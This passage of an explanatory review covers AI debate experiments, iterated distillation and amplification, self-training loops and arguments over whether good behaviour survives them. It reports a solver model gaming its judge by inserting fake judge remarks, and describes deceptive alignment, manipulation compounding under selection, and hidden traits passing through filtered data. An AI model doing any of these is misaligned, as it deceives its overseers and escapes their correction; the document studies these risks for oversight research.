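When the judges were models with no assigned beliefs, the five commercial ones were already 85% to 93% accurate before debate, probably because they had seen the facts in training. Debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. It also fell under consultancy, and that drop was significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

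Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false belief. Overall accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. The instructions were to stay in character but also to revise the belief if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that keeps a false belief may therefore be following only the instruction to stay in character.

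Panels of model judges did little better. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so somewhat more often when their own answer was right than when it was wrong. The accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges discussed the debate. But these judges also had different invented personas, so the gain may not come from the mixture of models.

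### Debate as a training signal

These experiments all test whether debate helps a judge assess answers from a model that is already trained, whereas the original proposal was to train the model on the judge's verdicts. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) similarly distinguishes training methods that make honesty a model's best policy from checks that catch false statements as the model makes them. Debate could be useless as a check on today's models and still be valuable in training, because training gives a model thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge.

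Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this by training one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The judge, the smaller Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout. It voted eight times on whether an answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that called the answer correct, and the critic received the rest. The baseline had no critic. The researchers used the real answers only to measure progress.

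Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It inserted remarks that pretended to come from the judge, and was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it checked less and less. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak.

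| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a criticism | 74.7% |
| Checked against the real answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only reward and the real answers, a gain of only 2 percentage points. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy didn't decline later. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

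A reply from the solver added nothing with the normal judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, adding the reply brought final accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and one criticism. The later speeches in the May study may have seemed useless partly because its judges could already check solutions well and its debaters had not learned to mislead.

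Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). For each question it sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, and had a weaker model score the results. It then calculated what would happen if the solver or the critic kept only its best attempts. If the *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, the chance that the best of *n* random draws is the one at rank *r* is

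$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite has about an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, therefore imitates training pressure without changing the model.

On programming problems, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the critic's strongest criticisms gave no measurable further gain. Replies helped on code and ARC-AGI puzzles and hurt on formal proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, partly because the samples cost about $500 per question.

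This appears to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, where using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked about as well as using no critic, or worse. The amount of optimization pressure may explain the difference. Choosing among 50 samples can't produce a trick that the model would almost never try, while a long training run can find such a trick and apply it to every question. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver learns to fool it. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same models and tasks to check.

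### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Debaters | Judge's disadvantage | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | Limited access to the text | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People, GPT-4 | Hidden text | Beat consultancy with people, no help with GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Language models | Hidden text | +28 points over no help |
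| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024 | Language models | Hidden text or less skill | Beat assigned consultancy, mixed against no help |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | One model, before and after training | Hidden text | About +4 points from training |
| Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026 | GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B | Less skill | Worse than open consultancy in 11 of 16 cases |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, May 2026 | Five stronger models | Less skill | +14 to +16 points in three pairs, none in two |
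| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026 | A model in training | Less skill, once training had begun | +2 points at the peak, and no later collapse |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Less skill | A critic helped, optimising it did not |
| Carro and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Less knowledge, false beliefs | +16 points for people, mixed for models |

Hidden information explains part of the pattern. A judge who cannot see the text starts near chance, and an accurate quotation helps even if the argument around it is poor. If the judge can see the whole problem and still can't solve it, they need a claim that is easier to check than the solution, such as an input on which a program fails. Critics can often provide such a claim about code. There may be no similarly checkable claim behind an expert's judgment about a research plan, and none of these studies tested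 that kind of task.

What a judge already knows also limits how much debate can help, so one way to compare studies is by the share of the judge's errors that debate removed. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, removing 70% of their errors. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate removed 28% of the human judges' errors and 37% of GPT-5.2's, although GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by only 5.6 points. By this measure GPT-5.2, the best model judge, gained more than the people did, so the contrast between people and models in that study depends partly on their initial accuracy.

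Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is intermediate, since a judge close to the debaters has little to learn and a very weak one can't follow the argument. The small open models that judged in their experiments did badly, which fits this explanation. But their human judges improved, even though they presumably knew least compared with the debater, Claude Opus 4.5. A single scale of "judge strength" probably hides the different ways in which people and small models are weak.

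### What applies to weak imitators

Most of these studies paired a weak judge with a strong assistant, so they don't show whether two weak models become more capable by debating. In a hidden-text debate, for example, either debater could have given the best possible verdict alone after reading the text.

The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment come closest to perfect imitators, because exact copies of them would have helped the judge just as much. GPT-4's failure in the same study suggests that rough copies might not have, although GPT-4's training also went beyond imitation. Arnesen and colleagues started with a model trained to imitate debaters, but the improvement they measured came from training it to win.

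The test with Qwen3.5-122B as judge is closer to amplification because the proposer, critic and judge were the same model. Debate raised the judge's score by 3.3 points over consultancy (95% interval 0.8 to 5.8), and the critic's opening alone raised it by 4.6 points over seeing only the solution. So copies of one model can help one another assess an answer, at least on code, where they can check a specific objection. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters, so this small gain may not carry over to other tasks.

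Better assessment leads to better answers only if the group can choose among several attempts or train on the verdicts. In the DeepMind experiment, the model started out slightly worse than its judge at mathematics and overtook it during training. A judge's verdicts can therefore help train a model that surpasses the judge, but this training meant that the model was no longer an imitator.

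## Iterated distillation and amplification: training each model on the group before it

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is meant to produce more capable models while training them only to imitate. The first model imitates a person. The second imitates that person working with several copies of the first model, and each later model imitates a group built from the model before it.

### The loop

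Let H be the person and M₀ a model that imitates H on easy questions.

1. *Amplify.* H takes a harder question, splits it, gives the parts to copies of the current model and combines their replies.
2. *Distil.* Developers train a new model to give H's final answers directly, in a single run.
3. *Repeat.* The new model replaces the old copies, and H moves on to harder questions.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares this to a recursive program, with the easy questions as the base case and H's way of splitting questions as the recursive step. A reader of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* pointed out that if the first model answers at random, the first round amounts to ordinary imitation of H. The same person stays in charge throughout and only the assistants change, though another reader mistakenly thought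 that each trained system took over H's role.

H splits each question only once per round. The copies that receive the parts answer them without asking anyone else, because they have already learned from training what a group would say. A commenter on the same post calculated how many people each model imitates. Suppose M₀ is useless and H consults two copies in every round. M₁ imitates one person. M₂ imitates a person helped by two copies of M₁, which makes three people. M₃ imitates seven, and M<sub>*n*</sub> imitates 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1.

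With five copies per round, M₇ stands in for 19,531 people, as many as in a full tree with six levels of delegation. But each answer in its training data took only H's work and five calls to M₆. Evans and colleagues consider this a key property of the method, since the number of calls in a full tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If training worked perfectly, the models would get closer to HCH with each round.

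### AlphaGo Zero and the missing win condition

This scheme is modelled on AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes promising moves for a given position. A search then explores what might follow from those moves and usually finds better ones. The network is trained to predict the search's choice, so the next search starts from better proposals. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. Such methods are also called expert iteration, where the expert is the search.

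The rules of Go determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero's network also learns to estimate each player's chance of winning, and the results of finished games correct those estimates. IDA has no such outside measure. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal, and iterated amplification as building one up from scratch.

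OpenAI's example is defending a computer network. A person can't judge the security of the whole network but can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The person can also split the task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The loop could turn these small judgments into training data for the whole task. But if the person forgot to ask about interactions, the models would learn to omit that question too, and unlike in a game, there would be no loss to reveal the mistake.

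Either loop can reach a fixed point. Once AlphaGo Zero's network can predict exactly what the search will choose, further training on the search's choices won't improve it, even if it still plays imperfectly.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on an agent X, a transformer trained from scratch. They also trained a model, H′, to predict H's moves, so that they did not have to consult H for every training example. Four processes ran at the same time.

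1. H answered some questions with X's help, and the system recorded every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ learned from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with X's help.
4. X learned to give the answers from process 3 directly.

H′ had to keep learning because H responds differently to good replies than to the nonsense X produces at first. To keep training stable, process 3 used an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

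In each task, X received a set of facts and had to answer questions about them. H could always look up single facts correctly, but had to ask X about everything else. The researchers gradually increased the problem size from 8 to 64 elements.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does *x* end up after *k* applications of a rule? | Apply the rule half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
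| Expression evaluation | What is *x*, given definitions such as *x* := *f*(*y*, *z*)? | Evaluate *y* and *z*, then look up *f* | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing *x*? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from *x* to *y*? | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |
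| Wildcard search | What do the values of *f* add up to over all inputs matching 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while H handled between 6,000 and 24,000 queries. H could handle so few because a rule for splitting a problem is much simpler to learn than the whole task. X still needed a very large number of examples, but H′ and X generated them. This only roughly doubled the computation per question, because each answer took three to ten calls to X and H′ to produce, and X then trained on it about ten times.

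The most important simplification was that H was a hand-written program. The researchers already knew a correct way to split every problem, so the experiments show that the training can be stable and efficient when the splits are right, but not whether people could split harder problems. Evans and colleagues add that each task had its own model, which only had to split problems into smaller ones of the same kind. Christiano and colleagues also expected that many important applications would use the group to define a reward and train X to maximise it, in which case X would no longer be an imitator.

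### Thirteen steps through a permutation

Permutation powering shows how the rounds build on one another. A permutation σ sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, and no two numbers go to the same place. Write σ<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*) for the place that *x* reaches after *k* applications. H can look up single applications and uses two rules:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)),\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma(\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))).$$

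Applying σ 13 times gives σ¹³(*x*) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(*x*))). Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1.

| Round | Powers X learns | H's work in this example | Answer X learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | Look up σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 2 and σ(2) = 7 | σ³(1) = 7 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | Ask X for σ³(1) = 7 and σ³(7) = 4 | σ⁶(1) = 4 |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | Ask X for σ⁶(1) = 4 and σ⁶(4) = 2, then look up σ(2) = 7 | σ¹³(1) = 7 |

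Two more rounds reach the 63rd power, the highest in the experiment. The real training had no separate rounds, and X learned to compute higher powers as its answers on lower ones became reliable.

Without X, a tree for σ¹³(1) would need seven copies of H, one for the thirteenth power, two for the sixth and four for the third. In the third round, H asks X only two questions. After training, X answers in one run and could use a shortcut. For example, if 1 returns to itself after five applications of σ, then 13 applications give the same result as three.

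The shortest-path task differs because H answers one of its questions by asking X the same question rather than a smaller one. To find the first step from *x* towards *y*, H asks X for that step, gets an alternative either from X or by picking a random neighbour of *x*, and keeps whichever seems better. A tree that expanded this question in full would never end, since every copy would ask it again. The loop can still use the question because X always gives some answer, and each comparison can replace that answer with a better one. This process is closer to AlphaGo Zero's search than to dividing a problem into parts.

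### How the loop loses capability

H may ask subquestions that X was rarely trained on. If the researchers had chosen powers from 2 to 63 at random, only 3% of the training questions would have been about squares and cubes, and all the higher powers depend on these. They sampled the five ranges of powers equally often instead, which raised the share to 20%. This was easy because they knew every subquestion in advance. For a task like designing a transit system, developers would have to guess what H and the copies would ask. Evans and colleagues warn that a distilled model usually makes larger errors on questions unlike its training data, which causes problems both in later rounds and when the model is used.

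Errors also pass from one depth to the next. In permutation powering, X was always less accurate than the group it was learning from. The group was in turn slightly less accurate on each new level than X was on the level below, since it needed several right answers from X at once. Suppose X matches the group's answer with probability 1 − δ, errors are independent, and H needs two right answers from X. If *a<sub>n</sub>* is X's accuracy on the questions it learns in round *n*, then

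$$a_{n+1}=(1-\delta)\,a_n^{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_n=(1-\delta)^{2^{n}-1}.$$

With δ = 1%, accuracy is 99% in the first round, 93% in the third and 73% in the fifth. The exponent is the number of people the model stands in for, so distillation takes less computation than a full tree but accumulates errors just as quickly.

The experimental results were better than this calculation suggests, because X kept training on the lower levels while it learned the higher ones, and δ shrank. H could also return a question mark when X's replies contradicted one another, which kept some errors out of the training data. Like any imitator, X could correct scattered errors in its training data, but not errors that the group made every time.

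Some groups do too much work for one run of any model to reproduce. A small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single run even from correct examples, and Evans and colleagues say that a single call cannot in general do the work of an exponentially large tree. They recommend keeping both the group and the distilled model, which would answer the questions it is confident about and pass the others to the group. This requires the model's confidence to be accurate, but standard neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

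Progress stops when the group's advantage is no larger than what training loses. Write *q* for the quality of a system's answers. Then

$$q(M_{n+1})-q(M_n)=\underbrace{\big[q(\mathrm{Amp}(M_n))-q(M_n)\big]}_{\text{gain from the group}}-\underbrace{\big[q(\mathrm{Amp}(M_n))-q(M_{n+1})\big]}_{\text{loss in distillation}}.$$

If the group scores five points above one copy and the student finishes two points below the group, the round improves the model by three points. Once the group's lead falls to two points, the models stop improving, even though the group is still better than its members. It can then be worth deploying the group instead of a single model. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, similarly searches before each move in a competitive match.

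### Repeated training with and without an answer key

Many current systems repeat parts of this loop, with training signals from different sources. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a large language model of that name, describes one version. The developers first trained the model by imitation, then used reinforcement learning on tasks such as web search, rewarding correct final answers. When progress levelled off, they replaced the original imitation data with the improved model's responses, trained a better starting model on them and resumed reinforcement learning. The distillation is the same as in IDA, but known answers take the place of H.

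Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, gave their models correct answers only to small problems. A model trained on sums of up to 16 digits, for example, can often do 17-digit sums too, so in each round the model solved slightly larger problems and then trained on its own solutions. With numbers written last digit first, a model with 14 million parameters went from 16-digit to 100-digit addition at near-perfect accuracy.

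When the numbers were written normally, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The model's wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded any answer more than slightly shorter than the longest in its batch. After 60 rounds with this filter, a model that started with 10-digit sums was more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits.

Multiplication required filtering answers by vote, so the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On five-digit by six-digit problems, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. Separately trained models vary more than copies of a single model, which probably made their errors less alike. After seven rounds without a filter, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems was 13.7%. With both the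 vote and the length filter, it was nearly perfect, and by round 31 near-perfect accuracy extended to nine-digit numbers.

When training without a filter failed, wrong answers made the next model worse, and that model then produced more of them. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". No outside check corrected the answers to the larger problems, but the researchers knew which problems were slightly harder than the last and that a correct answer to a longer problem should be long. Most research questions have no scale of difficulty or expected answer length.

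### J-Zero

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to improve the judge instead of the answers. Its three models are a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. The Solver's reward rises with its score, while the Challenger's falls. A fixed Judge can teach the Solver only what the Judge can already recognise, so the researchers train the Judge as well.

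For this they need pairs of answers in which they have some reason to expect one to be better. To make what they call subtask-amplification pairs, the Challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. When the task was planning a family's week in Paris, the parts were transport, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. The Judge then learns to prefer the combined answer to one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

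To test whether the combined answers were better, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the pairs. The combined answer won only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration and less than half the time in the first three, so most of these early pairs trained the Judge to prefer the worse answer. Later, the combined answer won about 70% to 80% of the time. Splitting tasks helped only once the Solver could do the parts reliably. In the early iterations, the Judge relied on pairs that compared the Solver's answer with the Challenger's attempt at the same task. The Solver's answer won 87.9% of these comparisons at first and about 66% later.

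The table shows average benchmark scores for a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Full method, ten iterations | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| Without the subtask-amplification pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| With a Judge that never changes | 52.7 | 16.4 |

The version with a fixed Judge kept up for three iterations and then levelled off. Two earlier methods the researchers tested peaked after two iterations. But the subtask-amplification pairs themselves added only 1 to 2 points. With a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the full method raised the scores by just 1.9 and 0.4 points.

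J-Zero is only partly an example of IDA, because the Solver learns by reinforcement to get high scores from a Judge that has seen the combined answers, rather than learning to imitate those answers. The loop uses no answer key or human raters, but the system does depend on outside information. The Judge started as an existing reward model, already trained to predict which answers people prefer, and the researchers stopped each run when its benchmark scores began to fall. Developers working on questions without a benchmark would not know when to stop.

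Chu and colleagues avoided having the Judge label its own training pairs, since this could reinforce its biases. Other systems do let a model score its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single round of such training can fail with probability of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\kappa_0/n},$$

where *n* is the size of the sample and κ₀ is large when the starting model is badly conditioned. Further rounds reduce the influence of the starting model exponentially. In this account, the early rounds make the model more consistent with itself and do not try to fit an outside preference. This may explain why repeated rounds can work where one fails, but a model can also be consistently wrong.

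### Copies of copies

Without the amplification step, each model imitates the one before. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied how this affects a model's character. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or a superstitious belief in luck, then trained each new model on text from its predecessor. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

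When every round started again from the original model, the trait usually stayed about the same or faded. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. This happened in 12 of the 270 runs in which models learned from free-form documents. Amplification was also fragile in the experiments with chat responses. One model's belief in luck grew stronger when it began with 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth round when it began with 26. When the researchers repeated a run in which the belief had grown, using new random numbers, none of the ten repeats reproduced the increase.

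Traits did grow reliably under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. The favoured answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, and each round continued from the latest model. The training therefore kept pushing in the same direction. Restarting from the original model each round mostly stopped the growth.

The study measured traits and had no outside check, so it provides little direct evidence about capability. It also leaves open whether values survive a loop that includes amplification. But its imitation runs show that repetition alone usually adds nothing to what a model has already learned. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the improvement came from somewhat harder problems and, where needed, from filters. Roe and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which training on a model's own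 outputs improved their quality under certain conditions.

Repeated copying can also make models worse, an effect that researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, found that both quality and variety decline as models train on their predecessors' output. Sampling alone can cause the loss of variety. Suppose a model gives a rare but correct answer 1% of the time, and its successor learns from 100 of its outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the rare answer, and the successor will then never give it. If each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample of *n* outputs, and *D<sub>t</sub>* is the chance that two outputs of model *t* differ, then on average

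$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}\mid D_t]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)D_t.$$

With 100 outputs per round, variety halves in about 69 rounds. This would gradually lower the coverage of any amplifier that selects from many attempts.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that keeping real data alongside the generated data can prevent collapse. Lee and colleagues also did this, mixing the original problems and their correct answers into the training data in every round. In IDA as first proposed, H keeps making new decisions about how to split questions and combine replies, so fresh human data enters each round. The amount of fresh data depends on how often developers let a model such as H′ take H's place.

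## Does good behaviour survive repeated amplification and distillation?

After enough rounds of iterated distillation and amplification, a model may do work that no person could check. Christiano's argument for trusting it anyway has the form of a mathematical induction. It has three premises, in which *G*(M) means that a model or group M behaves well.

1. The first imitator behaves well: *G*(M₀).
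2. Combining copies preserves good behaviour: if *G*(M<sub>*n*</sub>), then *G*(Amp(M<sub>*n*</sub>)).
3. Training on the group preserves it too: if *G*(Amp(M<sub>*n*</sub>)), then *G*(M<sub>*n*+1</sub>).

If all three are true, every later model behaves well. Developers then never have to make a very capable AI safe from scratch, because they always have a well-behaved system that is almost as capable. As Christiano puts it, before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199.

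Good behaviour here allows a model to fail while trying to help its user, but not to work against its user. *G* has to keep this meaning as the models' tasks and powers grow. A spam filter that behaves well when it can only sort mail might not behave well if it could also send mail. The third premise therefore requires M<sub>*n*+1</sub> to behave well on harder tasks and with more options than M<sub>*n*</sub> had.

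Christiano's candidate for *G* is corrigibility, which means that a model tries to help its user and leaves the user able to correct it or switch it off. A corrigible model that slightly misunderstands what its user wants would still let the user point this out, whereas a model with slightly wrong values has a reason to stop people from changing them. If this is right, corrigibility tolerates small errors better than a full set of human values would. However, it may be just as hard to learn as those values.

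### Is an imitator of people safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a version of the first premise in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. A model that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. Since better training moves a model away from such behaviour, they argue, anyone who predicts disaster has to explain in detail how the training would go wrong.

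They answer six such explanations. One resembles the worry under *Just Imitate Humans?* that ideal planning is simpler to describe than human planning, so a learner might pick up ideal planning instead. They reply that no human has ever taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task. They add that even very thorough human work looks different, and that a learner clever enough to be dangerous should notice the difference.

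Another explanation is that a model must be able to plan to imitate people who plan, and it might then make plans of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a way to predict their effects. When the model imitates someone ordering computer parts by email, the routine uses that person's goal and options. It produces a plan, but the argument gives no reason why any part of the model would carry out a different plan of its own.

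The most influential explanation in AI safety is deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019 for models trained by reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitators. Training might produce a network that contains a planner with its own goal. The planner would infer that it is in training and that training will alter it if it predicts people badly. It would therefore predict them well to protect its goal, and pursue that goal once developers deploy the model. Until then, it would give the same answers as an honest imitator.

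Their first reply is about what the planner would have to believe. Training favours whatever helps to predict the next human action, and a planner can help with this while assuming that nothing exists after the current prediction. It would be more complicated, but no better at predicting, if it also believed that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its parameters will change, or that some later version will count as itself.

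The second reply is that training would gradually remove the planner. To pass as human, the network needs some part that works out what a human would do. The planner only decides to pass that answer on, and a fixed "yes" would work equally well. Training adjusts the planner's parameters along with the rest, and repurposing them makes the network more accurate. The planner can't steer these changes because it has only one acceptable choice during training.

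Cohen and Hutter are less sure of the second reply, because it depends on how developers build the network. They find it harder to defend when the same parameters both predict people and run the planner. They think training would still favour prediction in that case, but don't claim to have proved that the planner would disappear.

Their conclusion is also narrower than the first premise. It covers only extinction, and a faithful copy of a person can still lie or steal. It also covers only models that imitate individual humans, so it doesn't by itself apply to later rounds, in which each model imitates a group. After a few rounds, a single model can stand in for thousands of people who answer almost at once. What individual humans have done is poor evidence of what such a group would do, and a perfect imitation of the group would do any terrible thing the group would do. The two replies about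 hidden planners may carry over better, since they are about prediction in general.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long critique of Christiano's approach in 2018, had a different worry about the start of the induction. He argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than matching their skill. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but would need pencil and paper to imitate one. By the same reasoning, an AI that could imitate a person exactly would probably be more capable than that person. Developers would then have to trust a very powerful AI before the first round.

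Christiano replied that the first model can be a subhuman system of a kind that already exists. It would make many mistakes, but he only needs it not to work towards something harmful. This makes the first premise easier to satisfy, but it gives up exact imitation, so the argument depends more on the third premise.

### Decent members and an unsafe group

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the second premise. He imagined copies that each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. No everyday comparison explains the method well enough for an engineer to use it.

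The copies might manage it by following rules that together amount to a program that understands calculus. But then no copy would understand the method, so even well-meaning copies couldn't tell whether the group was using it for good or harm. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who doesn't know Chinese produces a conversation in it by following written rules for handling the characters. That person couldn't use the conversation to tell anyone which restaurants they like.

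Christiano agreed that a group of well-behaved agents may still behave badly, but thought that some specific optimisation pressure must cause this. His plan is to start with agents that aren't optimising for anything harmful, combine them in a way that adds no such optimisation, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful optimisation without knowing it, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

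Ordinary habits can push a model towards manipulation without anyone intending it. Suppose the person in charge reads plans from copies of the model until she finds one she likes. One plan in 1,000 is manipulative, and she always accepts those. The rest are honest, and she accepts one in ten of them. About 1% of the plans she accepts are then manipulative. If developers train each new model on the accepted plans and she keeps choosing in the same way, that share rises to about 9% in the second round, 50% in the third and 91% in the fourth.

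Christiano's condition would require the group to reach its plans by reasoning, without searching for whatever the person will approve. This may be too strict for some problems. For instance, it is unclear how a group could discover better ways of splitting questions than people already use, unless it tried many and kept those that somebody judged best.

The person in charge also depends on the copies to summarise evidence and predict what each plan would do. A summary can contain only true statements and still lead her to one conclusion, and copies of the same model will tend to slant their summaries in the same direction even if they don't conspire.

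### Keeping every message small

Even a decent copy could act badly after reading blackmail, a misleading philosophical argument or a strange string of text, and it could then include the same text in its replies to others. To prevent this, Christiano proposes security amplification, which would break inputs into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

This might work because developers could check how a copy responds to every possible message if the messages are short enough. If a message can have at most two words from a list of 1,000, there are about a million possible messages. At five words there are about 10<sup>15</sup>, which is far too many to check. The protection also applies only to individual copies, so the group might still reason its way, one harmless message at a time, to the conclusion the attacker wanted.

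Small messages also reduce capability. A person who reads a whole letter can sense that it is a threat, but someone who sees only two words of it can only apply a rule. A group of such people would need a huge rulebook, and its behaviour would depend more on the rulebook than on anyone's judgement. This raises Yudkowsky's objection again, along with the older doubt about whether hard tasks can be split up at all.

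Almost any group can be made safe by giving up enough capability. If every copy answers only simple sums, the group will never manipulate anybody. Calling a group safe therefore means little without stating what it can do.

### X and only X

The third premise would be easy to accept if distillation were perfect, because the new model would do exactly what the group does. Yudkowsky illustrated the value of exact imitation with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can test whether the program solves them, but it is much harder to test that it does *only* this, and doesn't also switch the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. He called this the "X and only X" problem. Training on a test for X leaves room for hidden extra behaviour. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer avoids this problem because it adds nothing that the programmer wouldn't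 have added.

When imitation is imperfect, the kind of imperfection matters more than the amount. A model that acts exactly like its demonstrator but is slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, whereas one that merely looks right to a human inspector could have any flaw the inspector can't detect. Distillation doesn't let developers choose between these, because ordinary training only reduces the average difference between the model's answers and the group's.

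Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and proposed two other safeguards. In *informed oversight*, a more capable overseer examines the actions of the model in training and has some information about how the model chose them. For example, a second model that shares parameters with the model in training could explain that model's decisions. At each step of the induction, the group Amp(M<sub>*n*</sub>) can serve as the overseer, because it should be more capable than M<sub>*n*+1</sub>, the model learning from it.

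The other safeguard is training for the worst case. A model that acts badly on one input in a million has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 random tests, but would act badly about a thousand times in a billion uses. Developers would therefore look for the inputs most likely to make the model act badly, try to prove that certain failures can't occur, or study the network closely enough to see why they won't occur.

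Christiano described both safeguards as hard, unsolved problems and said he would largely give up on his approach if either proved impossible. He pointed out that other approaches to AI safety face much the same problems, so he didn't see them as a reason to prefer an alternative.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

A simpler safeguard would be to read the group's answers and delete the bad ones before training on them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this with an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators, then train a student model on them. The student names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before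 training.

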